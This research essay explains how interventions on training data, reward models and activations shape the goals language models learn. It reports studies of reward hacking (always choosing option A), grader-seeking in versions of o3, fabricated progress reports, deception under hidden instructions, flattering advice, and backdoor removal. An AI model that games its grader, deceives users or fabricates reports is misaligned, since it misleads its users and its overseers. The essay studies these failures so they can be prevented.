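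## What happens when similar interventions are applied to language models?

A language model is a policy that maps the text so far to a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It usually has no separate world model that a designer could edit without changing the policy, because the same weights store information about the world and produce the model's answers. To change the model's experience, a designer can instead change the text it trains on, the reward model that scores its answers, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

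A language model's activations are an imperfect substitute for a world model's latent state. Changing them may alter how the model represents the situation, how it tends to respond, or both. In DreamerV3, the world model then simulates the consequences of such a change, but nothing does this in a language model.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a text version of the mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into questions with four options, and made two versions of the training data that differed only in the position of the right answer. It was always option A in the biased version and in a random position in the other. The reward was accurate for every question in both versions, but in the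 biased version a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

Ten models from three families were trained by reinforcement learning, then tested on 135 new problems with the right answer in random positions. After training on the shuffled version, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose the right answer about 67 per cent of the time and option A about 33 per cent. After biased training, it chose the right answer about 26 per cent of the time and option A about 99 per cent. The effect varied across models, and the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

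Some models could still do the mathematics but no longer used the result to choose an answer. A language model acting as judge found that the biased Qwen2.5-3B selected a wrong option despite reasoning that supported the right one in 66 per cent of problems, compared with 6 per cent after shuffled training. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, found this in 19 per cent of problems, compared with 0. The true rate is uncertain, but both checks show a large rise. These models had the information but based their choices on something else, much like the maze network that encoded the cheese's position and sometimes ran past it.

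Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful act and honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. Testing only the first order would have suggested that the model preferred harm, when it was only following the option's position. The result comes from one question sampled 50 times, so it shows the value of swapping the options better than it shows how far the bias spreads.

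Shuffling the answer options is the simplest form of counterfactual data augmentation. It moves the right answer, updates the label and needs no prediction of what would follow. Shuffling worked less well as a later repair than from the start of training. After 200 further training steps on shuffled questions, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning and choices agreed again, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84 per cent of the time in a 50-question test on subjects other than mathematics. Runs trained on shuffled questions from the start chose A 24 to 32 per cent of the time in the same test. A designer who tested only on mathematics could miss the remaining tendency to choose A.

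### Teaching a reward model what matters

A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but not whether an essay is good. For such tasks, developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

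where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, the reward model can fit many of the pairs by rewarding length, just as a reward predictor can learn to reward the corner.

Crome, a method that Pragya Srivastava, Harman Singh and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by adding two kinds of answer pairs to the reward model's training data. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine the score, such as accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the second kind of pair, the answers differ mainly in features that should not matter, and the pair is labeled a tie.

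The tie directly penalizes the reward model for relying on the proxy. Suppose a long answer scores 2 points more than an equally accurate short one. The reward model then predicts a 0.88 probability that people prefer the long answer, while the tie sets the target at 0.5, so training shrinks the gap in scores. Designers don't have to list the irrelevant features in advance, but the language model that writes the pairs has to identify which qualities matter.

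Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, by up to 5.4 per cent. It also helped when the reward model was used to pick the best of many answers, where a flawed model has more chances to pick one that exploits the flaw. These results don't show what goal a policy trained on the reward would learn, but they matter for goals because training a policy in new situations cannot correct its goal if the reward there is wrong.

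### Judging advice after seeing where it leads

People can also misjudge an answer because they have to guess its consequences. Suppose a shopper needs a laptop whose battery lasts ten hours, and the shop has none. An assistant that recommends one of the shop's laptops anyway may get five stars, while an honest assistant gets three. If people gave their ratings after using the laptop for a week, the honest assistant would probably score higher. Training on the immediate ratings rewards the assistant for distorting the shopper's prediction of how well the laptop will meet their needs.

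In 2025, Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS, to remove this incentive:

1. The assistant gives its advice.
2. A simulation continues the story. The shopper buys the laptop and finds out how long the battery lasts.
3. An evaluator sees the simulated outcome and only then rates the advice.
4. The assistant trains on these ratings.

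Experiments compared training on immediate feedback with hindsight training, which rates advice after simulating its outcomes, for assistants advising on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback made the assistants seem more helpful while serving users badly. Hindsight training produced assistants that served users' goals better, including in evaluations with people. A theoretical analysis shows that this benefit can survive even if the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world, because the rating no longer depends on a prediction that the advice has distorted.

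RLHS is the closest of these methods to superpower training, since the ratings cover consequences that never occur during training. However, only the evaluator sees those consequences, and the assistant just receives a better score. An assistant that cares about the shopper and one that cares about the later rating would give the same advice. Hindsight also helps only if the simulation includes the relevant consequence, such as the shopper running the battery down.

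### Supplying or removing a trait during fine-tuning

Changes to activations can steer what a model learns without altering its training data. To find the direction for a trait, such as flattery, researchers average the activations when a model shows the trait and subtract the average when it does not. Call the result $v$. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues used such directions, which they named *persona vectors*, in a 2025 method for fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach a bad trait. During training, they push the activations $h$ *towards* the trait:

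$$h' = h + c\,v$$

They remove the push afterwards. To see why this helps, suppose the training answers fit best when the model's flattery level is 3, and its current level is 1.

| Push during training | Level the weights must learn to supply | Level after the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| +2 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 5 | 5 |

With a push of +2, the model's output already fits the training answers, so training puts no pressure on the weights to change in this respect. Subtracting flattery during training would backfire, because training would change the weights to compensate. In Brown and Young's equations for preferences, training likewise changes a policy only in proportion to a gap. Real networks don't follow this table exactly, but Chen and colleagues found that the push limited the growth of unwanted traits and did less damage to general ability than subtracting the trait after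 training.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept during training instead. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 that encodes the concept, the method replaces the activations with

$$h' = h - d\,(d^{\top}h)$$

so later layers receive no information along $d$, and the model has to fit the training data in some other way. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which can make models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Ablation cut such answers roughly tenfold without making the models worse at the training task.

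Both methods bias learning towards one of the explanations that fit the data, without adding a situation that distinguishes between them. Verbal explanations similarly biased what Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned. A designer needs to know which trait or concept to target, but does not need examples in which it leads to a bad result.

*Latent adversarial training* uses activations for a different purpose. It searches for the change that does the most to bring out a bad answer, then trains the model to answer well despite it:

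$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_\theta(h + \delta,\, y_{\text{good}})\Big]$$

The loss $L$ is high when the good answer $y_{\text{good}}$ is improbable. In 2024, Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues used a version of this method to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, with far less computation than a leading method that searched for adversarial text. It also helped remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off, even when the researchers did not know the trigger. As with worst-case changes to a world model's latent state, training holds the target fixed, so the model learns to respond the same way despite the change. Designers want this consistency in refusals, but it does not show why the model refuses.

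### When training works around the intervention

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested several of these ideas on a realistic training pipeline. Post-training usually maximises reward while penalising a model for moving far from its starting point, $\pi_0$. The best policy under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

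where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $r$ contains an accidental bonus for some trait, the best policy will show more of that trait. A designer can compensate by pushing the activations, by asking for the trait in the prompt during training and dropping the request later, or by filtering the data. *Reward shaping* corrects the score itself:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

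Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. This is the nearest counterpart to cutting the link between the corner and predicted reward.

In a first test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits, including a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5 per cent of the training examples. All four methods could reduce the traits, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

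Bhalla and colleagues then looked for problems that nobody had planted in Dolci, a widely used open dataset of answer pairs with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. By comparing features of the model's activations on preferred and rejected answers, they predicted fairly accurately how groups of features would change in training ($R^2 = 0.9$). Some preferred answers complied with harmful requests that the rejected answers refused, and models trained on Dolci became more willing to comply with such requests.

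To strengthen refusals, Bhalla and colleagues first steered the activations while the model processed the *preferred* answers. This worked poorly. After training, adding the refusal direction affected the model less than before, and recalculating the direction for the trained model only partly restored the effect. The researchers suggest that the model learned to comply by another route, because the data still rewarded compliance and the steering acted on only one route to it. They offer this as a plausible explanation and did not trace the new route.

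Steering the *rejected* answers worked better. In the harmful pairs, these answers are the refusals, which training makes less probable. Bhalla and colleagues added the refusal direction while the model processed these answers. On their account, the added direction explains the refusal, so training does less to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse. Reward shaping was the most consistent method across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It changes what training rewards without restricting how the model achieves it, so the model gains less from a workaround.

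*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that workarounds exist. The researchers removed or weakened the refusal direction in the weights of five models, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data in which about 0.1 per cent of the answers were refusals. The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent, and fine-tuning brought it back to 61 per cent. But fine-tuning never restored more than 0.79 per cent of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models were refusing through some other mechanism.

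When Glass and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on a different dataset, which opposed the edit more weakly, the refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent. How strongly the training data opposes the edit therefore seems to matter more than the edit does. They made a permanent edit before training, whereas a persona vector acts only during training, so the result raises a concern about the persona-vector method but doesn't test it directly.

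Even without a workaround, a designer may be unable to isolate the trait. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually changed too. They also targeted four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including flattery in answers about physics. The best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable for only one, inventing web links. If a network represents flattery about physics as part of flattery in general, it contains little specific to physics that a correction could change.

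### Training what a model would say if interrupted

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a method that trains neither the behaviour nor the activations directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from a way of reading a model's silent reasoning. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activations at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

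$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

This gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. The researchers found that the model also uses these directions in reasoning it doesn't write out. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction while the model silently worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

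If a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say could change how it reasons. *Counterfactual reflection training* tests this:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts ten thousand tasks, and the researchers cut each one off at a random turn.
2. They add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model writes a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave.
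4. The researchers delete the principles and train the model to produce the reflection. The training loss covers only the reflection, never the actions in the task.

They then tested the model on two benchmarks without any interruption. The first has 27 long transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model has to write a progress report. The second has 100 role-play scenarios in which hidden instructions tell the model to deceive the user. Scores run from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for open deception.

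| Condition | Fabrication score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, ethics directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, ethics directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, tokens such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active inside the model before it wrote anything. The last two rows show the effect of removing the directions for such tokens. The removal eliminated nearly all of the improvement on fabrication, so the new internal content was producing the honest reports. It eliminated only part of the improvement on deception, and some of that effect was not specific to the training, because the removal also made the original model more deceptive.

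This is strong evidence that training on unspoken reflections can change behaviour, and unusually good evidence of how it does so. But it comes from one model, and every test case contains something to confess or disclose, so the benchmarks would not reveal whether the model had also started to confess to things it had not done. A model that values honesty and one that expects a grader to reward honesty might also score similarly.

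### Does variety fix the goal?

The maze experiments suggest fixing a wrong goal by training in more varied situations, so that the proxy stops working. But with a capable language model, the reward itself may be a proxy that keeps working however varied the training is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its output.

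| Training situation | Reward for doing what developers intend | Reward for doing what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is right | 1 | 1 |
| The grader is wrong | 0 | 1 |

In the mazes, a designer could move the cheese and give no reward for reaching the empty corner. This doesn't work against a reward-seeker, because whenever the two goals diverge, the grader by definition rewards the reward-seeker. A reward-seeker misses out on reward only when it is mistaken about what the grader rewards, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training may then correct that belief without changing the goal.

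The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a more general version of this argument. Reward depends on what a model does, and many motives can produce the same actions, so training determines motives even less than it determines actions. For example, a model that is nice and one that is deceptively nice can behave identically throughout training. The essay also presents this as an opportunity for designers, because if they instil a better motive that earns just as much reward, training puts little pressure on the model to lose it. But the essay acknowledges that a method that changes the motives a model states may not change the ones that drive its behaviour.

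To tell such motives apart, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not work well, because models often recognise such prompts as tests. They instead fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If $R$ is the rate of behaviour $f$, the gap

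$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{developer prefers } f)$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party, and in short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

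| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents always described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference, so a model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the second condition, but the late version broke it less often. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model also tended to side with the grader over users or developers more often as the run progressed. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to exploit flaws in grading raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

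This is a choice test like the ones in the mazes, but it uses beliefs instead of cheese. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but it doesn't isolate variety as the cause, because the late version had also trained for longer. The invented documents may also differ in ways the researchers did not notice, and the results come from versions of o3 without safety training.

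The case against variety itself is theoretical so far. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate after training, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which could help researchers test arguments about variety.

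Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes. If they all use one kind of task, a trick that suits that task can earn reward in all 1,000. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each trick is useful in only 10 episodes, while working out what the grader rewards is useful in every one. Working out what the developers want is also useful in every episode, as long as the grader is right. Variety therefore weakens narrow proxies, such as always choosing option A, but doesn't favor either of the two general strategies. The grader's mistakes favor the reward-seeking strategy, because only that strategy earns reward from them.

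Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate Højmark and colleagues' result using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature of o3's training mattered.
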